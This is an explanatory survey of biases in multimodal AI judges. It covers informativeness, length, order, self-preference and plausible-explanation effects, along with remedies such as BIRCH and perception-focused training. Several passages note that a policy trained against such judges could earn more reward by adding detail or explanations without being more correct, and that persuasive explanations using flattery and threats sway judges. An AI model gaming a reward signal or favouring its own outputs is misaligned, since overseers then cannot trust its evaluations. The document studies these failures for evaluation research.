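The low scores mean that these judges gain very little accuracy from the image. The image may still affect many of their verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the score. If the image turned 12% of a judge's verdicts from wrong to right and 11% from right to wrong, the score would be 1 point, although 23% of the verdicts had changed.

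### The pull of the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues suspected that the judges were relying on something in the text instead. They call an answer more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, for example by adding explanations, facts or context. For each pair of answers, they gave GPT-4o the question and both answers but not the image, and told it to decide which answer was more informative, ignoring correctness.

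These labels divide the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the less informative one. Favouring detail leads a judge to the preferred answer in the first group but misleads it in the second. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

For GPT-4o on MLLM-as-a-Judge, the bias was 59.0 points. Detail was misleading in 32% of the pairs, and overall accuracy was 66.45%. If $a$ is the accuracy on the first group and $b$ the accuracy on the misleading pairs, then

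$$0.68a + 0.32b = 66.45, \qquad a - b = 59.0$$

Substituting $a = b + 59.0$ gives $b = 66.45 - 0.68 \times 59.0 \approx 26.3$ and $a \approx 85.3$. GPT-4o was right on about 85% of the pairs where detail helped and about 26% of those where it misled. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, it would score about 56%, not far above chance.

A rule that always picked the more informative answer would score 68% on this benchmark, slightly more than GPT-4o scored when given the image. GPT-4o came close to following that rule. It picked the more informative answer in 85% of the pairs where people also preferred it and in 74% of the pairs where they did not.

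Zou and colleagues argue that the balanced figure better reflects the judges' real performance. The balanced set is a useful stress test, but the right mix of pairs depends on how the judge will be used. A developer who trains a policy against such a judge should expect the share of misleading pairs to grow, because the judge rewards added detail whether or not it is true.

The bias was 52.9 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, 40.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 29.5 for Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal. Despite its smaller bias, Phi-4-multimodal got only 59.2% of all pairs right, because it did worse than the others on the pairs where detail helped.

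#### How far to trust the split

GPT-4o labelled informativeness and was also one of the judges, so its text preferences may have influenced both the labels and its judgments, exaggerating its measured bias. But LLaVA-1.6-34B had an even larger bias of 60.2 points. People who followed the same instructions also agreed with most of GPT-4o's labels in samples of 100 pairs from each benchmark, with 91% agreement on MLLM-as-a-Judge and 94% on VL-RewardBench.

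Zou and colleagues call the misleading pairs "correctness-driven", but people can prefer a shorter answer for other reasons, such as clarity. Wrong labels also tend to make up a larger share of this group because it is smaller. If the less informative answer is really better in 30% of pairs and 5% of all labels are wrong at random, 32% of the pairs would count as misleading, and about 11% of those would have the wrong label, compared with 2% in the other group. A perfect judge would then score 89% on the misleading pairs, so label errors on this scale can't explain a score of 26%.

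#### Why length is not enough to explain it

More informative answers are usually longer, so the bias could simply be a preference for length. When Zou and colleagues split the pairs by length instead, GPT-4o's gap was 32.9 points, compared with 59.0 for informativeness.

They also had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose answers then differed in length by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 58.6 to 45.5 on VL-RewardBench, so about three quarters of it remained.

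The estimate of the remaining bias may be somewhat too high. The padded answer is usually the less informative one, and padding also makes it worse to read, so a judge that dislikes repetition would have another reason to reject it. Still, the result makes it unlikely that correcting for length alone would solve the problem.

### BIRCH: correct the answers first, then compare them

In one of Zou and colleagues' examples, a photo shows a black cat lying on a black laptop. Phi-4-multimodal preferred a caption that called the laptop silver, and listed the colour among the details the other caption missed. When the researchers asked the model to describe the photo, it wrote that the laptop was black.

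A simple remedy might be to have the judge answer the question first and then use its own answer as a reference. When Zou and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o improved on the misleading pairs but got worse on the others. The judges had started to reject correct details that were missing from their references. For a question about the make of a car, Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote a reference that included only the Volkswagen logo. It then dismissed as speculation an answer that described the car as electric or hybrid, although the photo showed a charging cable plugged into it.

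The final method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers. The judge first revises each answer against the image, correcting errors and removing unsupported claims, with a note on why. It then merges the two revised answers into one text, called an anchor, which should cover every detail that either answer mentions. If an answer identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 but the image does not show which model it is, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" in the anchor and adds that the exact model cannot be confirmed. Finally, the judge compares the original answers with the anchor.

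The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge in per cent, and the bias in points.

| Method | All pairs | Detail helps | Detail misleads | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

Across eight judges and both benchmarks, BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points. The extra text alone does not explain the gain, because GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, to 65.8%, when it wrote a caption of the image before judging. A general caption often leaves out the detail the answers disagree on. In the park example, the caption left out whether a name was visible, so the judge still accepted the invented one.

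The method needs no training, but it roughly doubles the time per verdict. With LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B on one GPU, the average time rose from 3.87 to 7.47 seconds. That is acceptable for ranking systems but a considerable slowdown in reinforcement learning.

BIRCH also leaves much of the bias in place, and GPT-4o still got fewer than half of the misleading pairs right. One reason is that the anchor can contain the same mistake as an answer. In a question about a chart of likes on TikTok, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but GPT-4o copied "5.2 million" from the wrong answer into the anchor and then chose that answer because it matched the anchor. In another case, the anchor was sound, but the judge still picked the more detailed answer, even though it didn't say what was inside a balloon.

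Weaker models gain less, probably because they are worse at correcting the answers. GPT-5 gave anchors written by Gemini-2.5-Flash an average correctness score of 4.38, compared with 3.10 for the original answers. Anchors written by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, compared with 3.21 for the originals.

### Misreading the image or following the text

In the cat and park bench examples, the judges could read the image but chose the wrong answer anyway. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. The paper says a judge shows perceptual judgment bias when it scores an answer with a false visual claim at least as high as the correct answer.

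They took correct answers to questions from MLLM-as-a-Judge and made copies that changed visual details, such as the colour or number of objects, but kept the reasoning plausible. Whenever a judge failed to prefer the correct answer, they checked whether the same model could answer the question directly. If it could not, they counted the error as a misreading of the image. If it could, they concluded that the judge had relied on the answer's text instead of what it could see in the image, an error they call response anchoring.

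The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all pairs. Flex-Judge is an open judge trained on text-only examples of reasoning, and Park and colleagues trained it further to produce Perception-Judge. The total for Qwen2.5-VL differs from the sum because of rounding.

| Judge | Misread the image | Followed the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
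| Perception-Judge-Flex-7B | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

Each of the three judges made more than half of its errors on questions it could answer by itself, so better perception alone would leave many of the errors unfixed.

The division between misreading and anchoring is approximate. If a model misreads the image but guesses the right answer to the direct question, the misreading counts as anchoring. A judge that misreads the image can also pick the right answer by luck, so the first column understates how often judges misread images.

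Park and colleagues also tested answers with both faulty reasoning and false visual details. The untrained judges recognised the correct answer more than 80% of the time in these pairs, but their accuracy fell by more than 10% when only the visual details were wrong. The judges seem to rely on flaws in the reasoning to find the worse answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, found that judges accept more wrong answers when a plausible explanation comes with them.

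### Training on answers with small visual errors

To reduce both kinds of error, Park and colleagues built a training set of about 3,000 examples in which the wrong answers closely resemble the correct one. They started from the preference dataset MMPR and removed examples that overlapped with their test data. They then built each example in four steps:

1. A VLM such as GPT-5 checks the preferred answer against the known correct answer. The researchers discard it if the two don't match, because the better answer in a pair can still be wrong.
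2. The model lists three to six visual facts that matter for the question but do not appear in its wording, such as "6 objects" or "cyan cylinder".
3. It rewrites the correct answer with some of these facts changed, keeping the format and the logic. The final answer must also change.
4. It writes another version that has both false visual details and a reasoning error.

The judge then scores the correct answer (C), the answer with only visual errors (V) and the answer with both kinds of error (B). The target order is C, V, B. A program rewards the judge according to how close its order comes:

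| Judge's order, best first | Reward |
|---|---|
| C, V, B | 1 |
| C, B, V or V, C, B | 2/3 |
| V, B, C or B, C, V | 1/3 |
| B, V, C | 0 |

Output in the wrong format earns nothing. The judge trains with GRPO on five outputs per example.

The reward is 2/3 whether a judge ranks V above C, which prefers a false description to a true one, or ranks B above V, which only confuses two wrong answers. A judge can also get a fairly high reward without the image. If it finds the reasoning error, ranks B last and orders the other two at random, it will average 5/6. It needs the image to do better, unless the rewriting leaves some other clue in the text. Park and colleagues reduce that risk by requiring the same format and level of detail, but only the wrong answers are rewritten. Training a text-only judge on the same data would show whether such a clue exists, as it did for POVID.

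Training lowered the total error from 23.5% for Flex-Judge to 14.3% for Perception-Judge. Anchoring errors fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, and misreadings fell from 9.4% to 6.7%. This is a large improvement for 3,000 training examples, but the test uses the same kind of altered answers as the training set.

Accuracy rose much less on the ordinary pairs of MLLM-as-a-Judge, from 62.3% to 64.5% without ties and from 51.4% to 52.0% with ties. A second judge, trained from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, improved from 66.3% to 69.1% without ties.

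In an ablation, Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on 10,000 examples in three ways. Accuracy without ties rose from 62.3% to 64.1% with ordinary MMPR pairs, 64.4% with the altered answers used as pairs, and 64.8% with the ordering reward. The ordering reward made more difference when the judge scored single answers, where correlation with human scores rose from 0.458 to 0.476. On these results, altered answers are a good way to teach a judge to catch false visual details, but they add little to its agreement with people on everyday comparisons.

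### Does a small drop mean that the judge ignores the image?

A judge could also get a low image reliance score because the text already reveals the better answer in most pairs, which leaves even a careful judge little to gain from the image. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* makes a version of this objection, arguing that in curated pairs the visually correct answer is often also the more fluent one, so accuracy can't show whether a judge used the image or the wording.

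This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it does not fully explain Zou and colleagues' scores. GPT-4o got 65.46% of the pairs right without the image, so it could have gained more than 34 points with it. If the remaining pairs had depended on visible facts that GPT-4o could read and use, its accuracy with the image should have been much higher than 66.45%. Some of those pairs surely depend on taste, which neither the text nor the image can settle. The small gain therefore has at least three possible causes: the judge does not use the image, it misreads the image, or the preference is a matter of taste.

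BIRCH helps to separate these causes because it uses the same pairs, images and models. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by more than 9 points when it had to correct the answers first, so at least some of the pairs must have contained information that the model could use but normally did not. However, a model can also remove a doubtful claim because it sounds speculative. Running BIRCH without the image would show how much of the gain comes from visual evidence.

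#### Questions that need the image

Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, avoided text-solvable questions. They had Gemini-2.5-Pro write new questions for images from 29 benchmarks, then used models and people to filter and revise them so that each question required the image. The judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, first with the real image and then with a black one. If the score falls from $y$ to $\hat{y}$, the relative drop is

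$$\frac{y - \hat{y}}{y - 1}$$

A fall from 9 to 3 gives 0.75, and a score that stays the same or rises counts as 0. The table shows the average drop for some of the judges.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.680 | 0.959 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.049 | 0.160 |
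| Average of all configurations tested | 0.287 | 0.516 |

Questions that can be answered from the text alone don't easily explain these results. GPT-5.1 kept most of its original score when it had no visual evidence for the answer, and even when the image showed something else. Gemini-3-Pro's scores fell almost to the minimum in both cases, so generative judges don't all have this fault to the same degree. The small differences that Zou and colleagues found come from older models and may not apply to every current judge.

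A judge that receives a black image might reasonably abstain from scoring, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges and allowed them to do so. The judges abstained in 6.5% to 26.1% of cases. When evidence was missing, the scores they still gave fell by even less than in the original test, partly because the abstentions had removed cases where the judges detected a problem. The judges still scored many answers that they could not check.

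Prompts that required the models to inspect the question, the image and the answer separately helped somewhat. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall reliability score across nine kinds of bias rose from 0.660 to 0.726, but LLaVA-Critic-7B's rose only from 0.647 to 0.653.

#### Changing one fact at a time

Removing the image also tests how a judge reacts to a missing image, which differs from how well it uses a real one. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* compared blank images with images from other questions. Four proprietary judges changed their verdict in 77% of cases with a blank image but only 57% with a wrong one. Four open models changed theirs less often with a blank image (24%) than with a wrong one (41%). A judge can thus react strongly to a blank image and still miss that an image doesn't match the answer.

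The paper's main experiment pairs a correct chain of reasoning with a copy that contains one false visual claim, and counts how often the judge scores the correct version higher on the original image. The two texts should be equally plausible, so a judge that ignored the image would succeed at most half the time. Across nine judges and four datasets, the rate was above 50% in 27 of 36 combinations. Some of those 27 rates are close to 50%, and two of the datasets have only 16 and 22 examples, but the overall pattern rules out that these judges generally ignore the image. Kumar and colleagues found further evidence of image use on parts of Multimodal RewardBench 2, where an untrained VLM's accuracy fell towards chance when the images were blank or shuffled.

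The experiment then edits the image so that the false claim becomes true. A judge that uses the image should now change its verdict on that claim. On the two larger datasets, which consist of charts and visual illusions, the typical judge did so for only about 54% of the edits whose content it could otherwise read. This result doesn't show whether the judge missed the other edits or noticed them and still followed the text. Park and colleagues' direct questions distinguish the two better, and the answers suggest that both happen often.

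The newest of the nine judges, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, preferred the correct reasoning in 87% of cases on average, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. It also followed the edited images 70% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o, after subtracting the verdicts that changed when the image was merely re-encoded. Newer models can be much better at using the image, but GPT-5.1's results in *MM-JudgeBias* show that developers can't assume this of a model because it is newer or more capable overall.

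## How explanations, order, length and authorship change verdicts

A judge may change its verdict on the same answer if an explanation is added or the answer moves to a different place in the prompt. Length and authorship also affect verdicts, but their effects are harder to isolate because both usually vary with quality.

### The same answer with and without an explanation

In October 2026, Cai and colleagues introduced JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark that keeps the image, question and answer fixed and varies only the explanation. The judge gets no reference answer and picks one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The lower two count as rejection and the upper two as acceptance.

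JUPE has 250 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 questions are easy, and the model wrote deliberately wrong answers to them.

GPT-5.4 mini also wrote the explanations. A plain explanation is written afterwards to justify the answer, while a chain of reasoning is the text the model produced with the answer. The persuasive explanations use 41 techniques, including flattery and threats. As controls, the researchers used an empty explanation, which mentions "key visual elements" but names none, and a mismatched explanation taken from another question in the same field. The table shows average rejection rates in per cent for 14 judges on the main set.

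| Text supplied with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain explanation | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Chain of reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive explanation | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Empty explanation | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5 | 54.0 |

Plausible explanations made the judges more lenient towards both right and wrong answers, an effect the paper calls plausibility capture. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain explanation, and the techniques with the strongest rhetoric worked no better than the others. Extra text alone did not make the judges more lenient. In the controls, an empty explanation made them slightly stricter, and a mismatched one led them to reject more than half of the right answers.

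Adding a plausible explanation could reverse even confident verdicts. When a judge had called an answer without an explanation "definitely incorrect", it accepted the same answer 36 to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% with an empty one.

Little of this shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. But the share of answers the judges accepted became a worse estimate of the share that were right. GPT-5.4 mini answered 47% of the main questions correctly. Calculating from the rates in the table, the judges accepted about 66% of its answers without an explanation and 79% with its reasoning.

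### Separating leniency from ability

Cai and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate a judge's leniency from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, and that the judge accepts the answer if this impression exceeds a threshold. The impressions of right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations, and the criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. If the judge rejects a share $W$ of the wrong answers and a share $R$ of the right ones, then

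$$d' = z(W) - z(R), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(W) + z(R)\big]$$

where $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area below it. A negative $c$ means that the judge leans towards acceptance.

Without an explanation, $W = 0.424$ and $R = 0.233$, so $z(W) = -0.19$ and $z(R) = -0.73$, which gives $d' = 0.54$ and $c = -0.46$. With a chain of reasoning, $W = 0.286$ and $R = 0.117$, so $z(W) = -0.57$ and $z(R) = -1.19$, which gives $d' = 0.62$ and $c = -0.88$. The threshold moved a long way towards acceptance, while discriminability barely changed.

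These figures use the average rates of all 14 judges. The paper instead calculates both quantities for each judge and then averages them, so its results differ slightly, with $c$ falling by 0.45 and $d'$ rising by 0.09. The 95% interval for the change in $d'$ runs from −0.10 to +0.31, so it is unclear whether the explanations helped the judges tell right from wrong. Their discriminability was low to begin with, since an unbiased judge with $d' = 0.54$ would be right only about 61% of the time.

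The effect of a lower threshold depends on how the verdicts are used. In Best-of-N selection, a lower threshold should not change the ranking if all candidates come with explanations and their scores shift equally. It does more damage when a verdict of "correct" earns a reward, because a policy could earn more by adding explanations without getting more answers right. It also distorts comparisons between a system that explains its answers and one that does not.

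#### Does more reasoning by the judge help?

The proprietary judges ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better with more reasoning. When six open models reasoned before giving their verdicts, plausible explanations raised their average rating of wrong answers by 10 to 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points without reasoning. The effect was 20 to 23 points when the researchers merged the explanation and the answer into one response. Ordinary VLM answers usually have this form, so the main results may understate the problem in practice.

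#### The two exceptions

The eight open judges rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often when the answers came with an explanation. Rejection rates also fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges, but not for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 67.7% with a plain one. Its threshold moved about as much with an empty explanation, so the content seems to have had little influence. With a plain explanation, GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more of the wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer of the right ones, so it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An empty explanation also made it better at this, which suggests that the content was not the only reason. In a separate test on everyday scenes, Luna rejected fewer wrong answers with an explanation (70.8%)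 than without one (75.0%), so it does not resist explanations for wrong answers in every setting.

#### When the judge knows the right answer

The 70 easy questions test whether judges are persuaded because they don't know the answer. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly on their own. They rejected 84% of the deliberately wrong answers, but only about 77% when the answers came with persuasive explanations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question correctly, yet its rejection rate fell from 86.4% to about 80%. This matches what Park and colleagues found with altered answers, where judges often followed the text although they could read the image. The drop was about 7 points here, compared with 12 to 14 on the main set, so knowing the answer does help.

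Judges can accept even more wrong answers when an explanation comes with a mark on the image. In the test on everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation and 50.3% with both the explanation and the box. The box only shows where the named object is, which does not make the answer right.

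#### How far instructions help

Cai and colleagues tried five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten of the judges. These judges rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers when no explanation was attached and 24.4% when a persuasive one was. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised the 24.4% to 30.4%, and telling them to work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warnings that the explanation might bias the judge or be persuasive had almost no effect.

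The better of the two instructions recovered less than 40% of the loss, and three quarters of its average gain came from two small models, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. It also raised the share of right answers that the judges rejected, from 11.3% to 14.3%. The signal detection criterion $c$ moved from −0.95 to −0.79, while sensitivity $d'$ moved only from 0.52 to 0.55, so the instruction mainly made the judges stricter.

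If only the final answer matters, removing the explanation before judging is a simpler remedy, as the judges told good answers from bad about equally well without it. This is not possible for open-ended answers, where the judge must also assess the explanation.

### Order

Researchers measure the effect of order by showing a judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, did this on VL-RewardBench and on 1,000 pairs from Multimodal RewardBench. They report three percentages: ordinary accuracy from a single random order, consistency (how often the judge picks the same answer in both orders) and pair accuracy (how often the judge is right in both orders).

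| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | VL-RewardBench | 62.9 | 80.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Multimodal RewardBench | 80.8 | 86.3 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VL-RewardBench | 75.4 | 88.8 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multimodal RewardBench | 85.8 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VL-RewardBench | 47.3 | 49.0 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Multimodal RewardBench | 54.0 | 48.2 | 41.9 |

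When the order of the two responses was swapped, GPT-4.1 changed its choice on a fifth of the VL-RewardBench pairs but only a seventh of the easier Multimodal RewardBench pairs. Order seems to matter most when the judge is unsure.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 look like extreme position bias, but they probably have another cause. When a judge picks different answers in the two orders, it is right in exactly one of them. With consistency $C$ and pair accuracy $P$, its ordinary accuracy should therefore be about

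$$P + \frac{1 - C}{2}$$

For GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench this gives 52.9 + 9.95, or about 62.9%, which matches the table. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gives 58.2%, nearly 11 points above the reported figure. Outputs without a usable verdict would explain the gap, because they count as errors in either order.

Low consistency does not prove position bias either, since a judge that guesses at random also gives inconsistent verdicts half the time. A better measure of position bias is how far the share of verdicts for the first answer departs from 50%. On text conversations, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found departures ranging from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Jwa and colleagues do not report this measure, but their consistency figures imply a departure of at most about 10 points for GPT-4.1 on VL-RewardBench. It would be that large only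 if all the inconsistent verdicts favoured the same position.

The effect of order can be larger when the answers are hard to tell apart. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four text judges saw pairs of summaries in both orders and had to choose one each time, with no ties allowed. They picked the same position both times for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge.

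#### Remedies for order effects

Voting helps little if a judge's order bias is stable. Five votes raised GPT-4.1's pair accuracy on VL-RewardBench only from 52.9% to 53.7%. Shuffling the order between votes works better in principle because opposite errors can cancel. Developers can also train a judge against the bias, as Kumar and colleagues did for MJ1 with a reward based on swapping the answers.

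Jwa and colleagues have the judge evaluate every pair in both orders, then do more work on the pairs with conflicting verdicts. For each of these, the judge writes an instruction specific to the pair, judges again and records what it could do better. After every four such pairs, it revises the general guidance it uses to write these instructions. The method runs at test time, without training or correct labels.

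On VL-RewardBench, the method raised GPT-4.1's consistency to 94.0% and its pair accuracy to 64.8%, at 3.9 times the cost of a single verdict. It cannot detect errors where GPT-4.1 gives the same wrong verdict in both orders, which had happened on about 27% of the pairs. That share rose to about 29% because some of the conflicts the method resolved ended in a consistent mistake, though most ended in the right verdict.

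Order effects can still occur when a judge scores one answer at a time, because the prompt lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that some text judges choose the first score option too often and others the last. Rotating the options removed this bias, but it clearly improved agreement with people in only 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. JUPE shuffles its four verdict options to avoid the same kind of bias.

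### Length

Measuring length bias is harder, since a longer answer may also be better. *Reliability without Validity* measures it by correlating the difference in length with the verdict, which can't separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for better ones. In *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) instead compare long and short answers whose correctness they know.

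Their benchmark, M-JudgeBench, came out in March 2026 and has 3,712 pairs. The researchers took questions from seven existing benchmarks and had four VLMs answer them many times, with short or long chains of reasoning. They then paired right answers with wrong ones. The right answer has the long chain in some of the 1,610 length pairs and the short chain in others. In a third group, the right answer is a bare result such as "Final Answer: 6", and the wrong one comes with a full chain of reasoning. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which judges chose the right answer.

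| Judge | Long chain right | Short chain right | Bare answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.5 | 61.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 72.0 | 47.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.4 | 33.5 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 52.6 | 60.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.3 | 76.9 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 45.5 | 52.5 | 35.5 |

Length bias can favour either longer or shorter answers. GPT-4.1 chose the long reasoning chain in 79% of the pairs where that chain was right and 66% of those where it was wrong, despite an instruction in the prompt not to prefer longer reasoning by default. Qwen3-VL-4B mostly chose the short chain. All the long chains came from two of the four VLMs, so some of these preferences may reflect those models' style as well as length.

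The very low scores on bare answers should be read differently, because Chen and colleagues built these pairs from questions that none of the four VLMs had answered correctly. A judge that also can't solve the question has little reason to trust a bare answer over a worked solution. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, since several strong models failed to reach them in many attempts. LLaVA-1.6-7B scores highest in this column, but it performs close to chance on most of the benchmark, so its result probably reflects guessing. The pairs still show what happens when only the wrong answer comes with an explanation, which is a harder version of the situation in JUPE.

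#### Errors in the reasoning behind a right answer

Another 738 pairs in M-JudgeBench test whether judges notice faulty reasoning when both final answers are right. A language model added one error to a good solution: a misread visual detail, a logical flaw, or a small slip such as a misspelling or swapped digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the clean version in 99.2% of pairs with visual errors, 97.5% with logical flaws and 92.5% with small slips. In the same order, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.8%, 58.4% and 41.3%, and R1-Reward, which was trained from it with reinforcement learning, scored 79.8%, 79.0% and 63.1%.

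A judge could score high on the visual errors without checking the image. In the paper's example, a family tree shows who has inherited a disease. The altered solution calls an affected daughter a son but later still describes her as female, so a judge could spot the contradiction from the text alone.

When the open model GLM-4.5V reasoned before giving its verdict, its accuracy on small slips rose from 68.3% to 99.2%. But reasoning also strengthened its bias towards long answers, and its accuracy fell from 46.2% to 34.2% when the short chain was right.

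#### Training data with every combination of length and correctness

To train better judges, Chen and colleagues generate pairs of solutions with a tree search. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solves a problem step by step, and the search branches from intermediate steps to try alternative continuations. A second VLM, Seed1.6-VL, guides which branches to pursue. The researchers group the finished solutions by correctness and length, then pair right and wrong solutions in all four combinations of short and long, so that length alone does not reveal the better answer.

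They added 13,000 such pairs to 142,000 pairs from public preference datasets. After training on the public data alone, Qwen3-VL-4B judged 97.9% of pairs correctly when the short chain was right but only 6.5% when the long chain was right, so it chose the short chain almost every time. Yet it picked the bare answer in less than 5% of the pairs where that answer was right. This pattern fits a preference for familiar answer formats better than a preference for short answers.

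| Qwen3-VL-4B | Long chain right | Short chain right | Bare answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40.3 | 76.9 | 3.5 |
| Supervised, public pairs only | 6.5 | 97.9 | 4.7 |
| Supervised, with tree-search pairs | 16.0 | 96.6 | 25.8 |
| Public pairs, then reinforcement learning on both kinds | 41.9 | 80.3 | 32.4 |

Adding the tree-search pairs to supervised training reduced the bias only a little. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of both kinds of pairs mostly undid the damage from the public data, returning the model to about where it had started on the two kinds of chain. It clearly improved on the untrained model only on bare answers. The researchers did not run reinforcement learning on public pairs alone, so the improvement could be due to the training method as much as to the new data.

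The same training raised the larger Qwen3-VL-8B from 50.8% to 62.4% on M-JudgeBench and from 63.9% to 80.8% on VL-RewardBench. Its score on Multimodal RewardBench, excluding the safety questions, stayed at about 65.5%. Training on public pairs alone had already raised its VL-RewardBench score to 77.2%, so the new method mainly improved the skills that M-JudgeBench tests.

### Authorship

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better, so how often it chooses them is not enough to measure the bias. Most research on self-preference concerns text, and there is little evidence about multimodal judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) notes that even for text, few researchers have tried to reduce the bias.

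Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, made the largest measurement. They had 12 VLMs each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions, with and without human captions for reference. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the average score that judge $j$ gives to the captions of model $i$, they standardise twice:

$$\phi'_{ij} = \frac{\phi_{ij} - \text{mean}_i(\phi_{ij})}{\text{std}_i(\phi_{ij})}, \qquad \tilde{\phi}_{ij} = \frac{\phi'_{ij} - \text{mean}_j(\phi'_{ij})}{\text{std}_j(\phi'_{ij})}$$

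The first step removes differences in how generous the judges are, and the second removes differences in caption quality. The value $\tilde{\phi}_{ii}$ is then how many standard deviations a model's rating of its own captions lies above the ratings that all the judges gave them.

All 12 models had positive self-preference values, with and without reference captions. Without self-preference, about half the values should have been negative. Without references, the values ranged from 0.86 for the open model Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B. Adding references did not reliably reduce self-preference. It lowered GPT-4o's value from 1.08 to 0.55 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 1.84 to 2.64.

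These values measure how unusual a model's rating of itself is, not how many points self-rating adds. If the other judges agree closely, even a small bonus produces a large value. The maximum possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B's rating of its own captions was a clear outlier.

A model that misreads an image when it writes a caption will probably misread it the same way when it judges, so favouritism may not be the only reason models score their own captions highly. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook pieces of wood for beehives, mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture and then gave its own caption full marks. Most of the other judges scored this caption below their averages.

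Related models also seem to favour one another. Among the four models built on Alibaba's Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 ratings of each other's captions were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training data or model.

#### A rough check on questions and answers

Koyama and colleagues say that their results do not directly show the same bias in visual question answering. JUPE offers a rough check, although it was not designed as one. Besides GPT-5.4 mini's answers, some of the judges evaluated 100 answers by Gemini 3 Flash, half of them wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge rejected without an explanation.

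| Judge | Answers by GPT-5.4 mini | Answers by Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.6 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5 | 42.0 |
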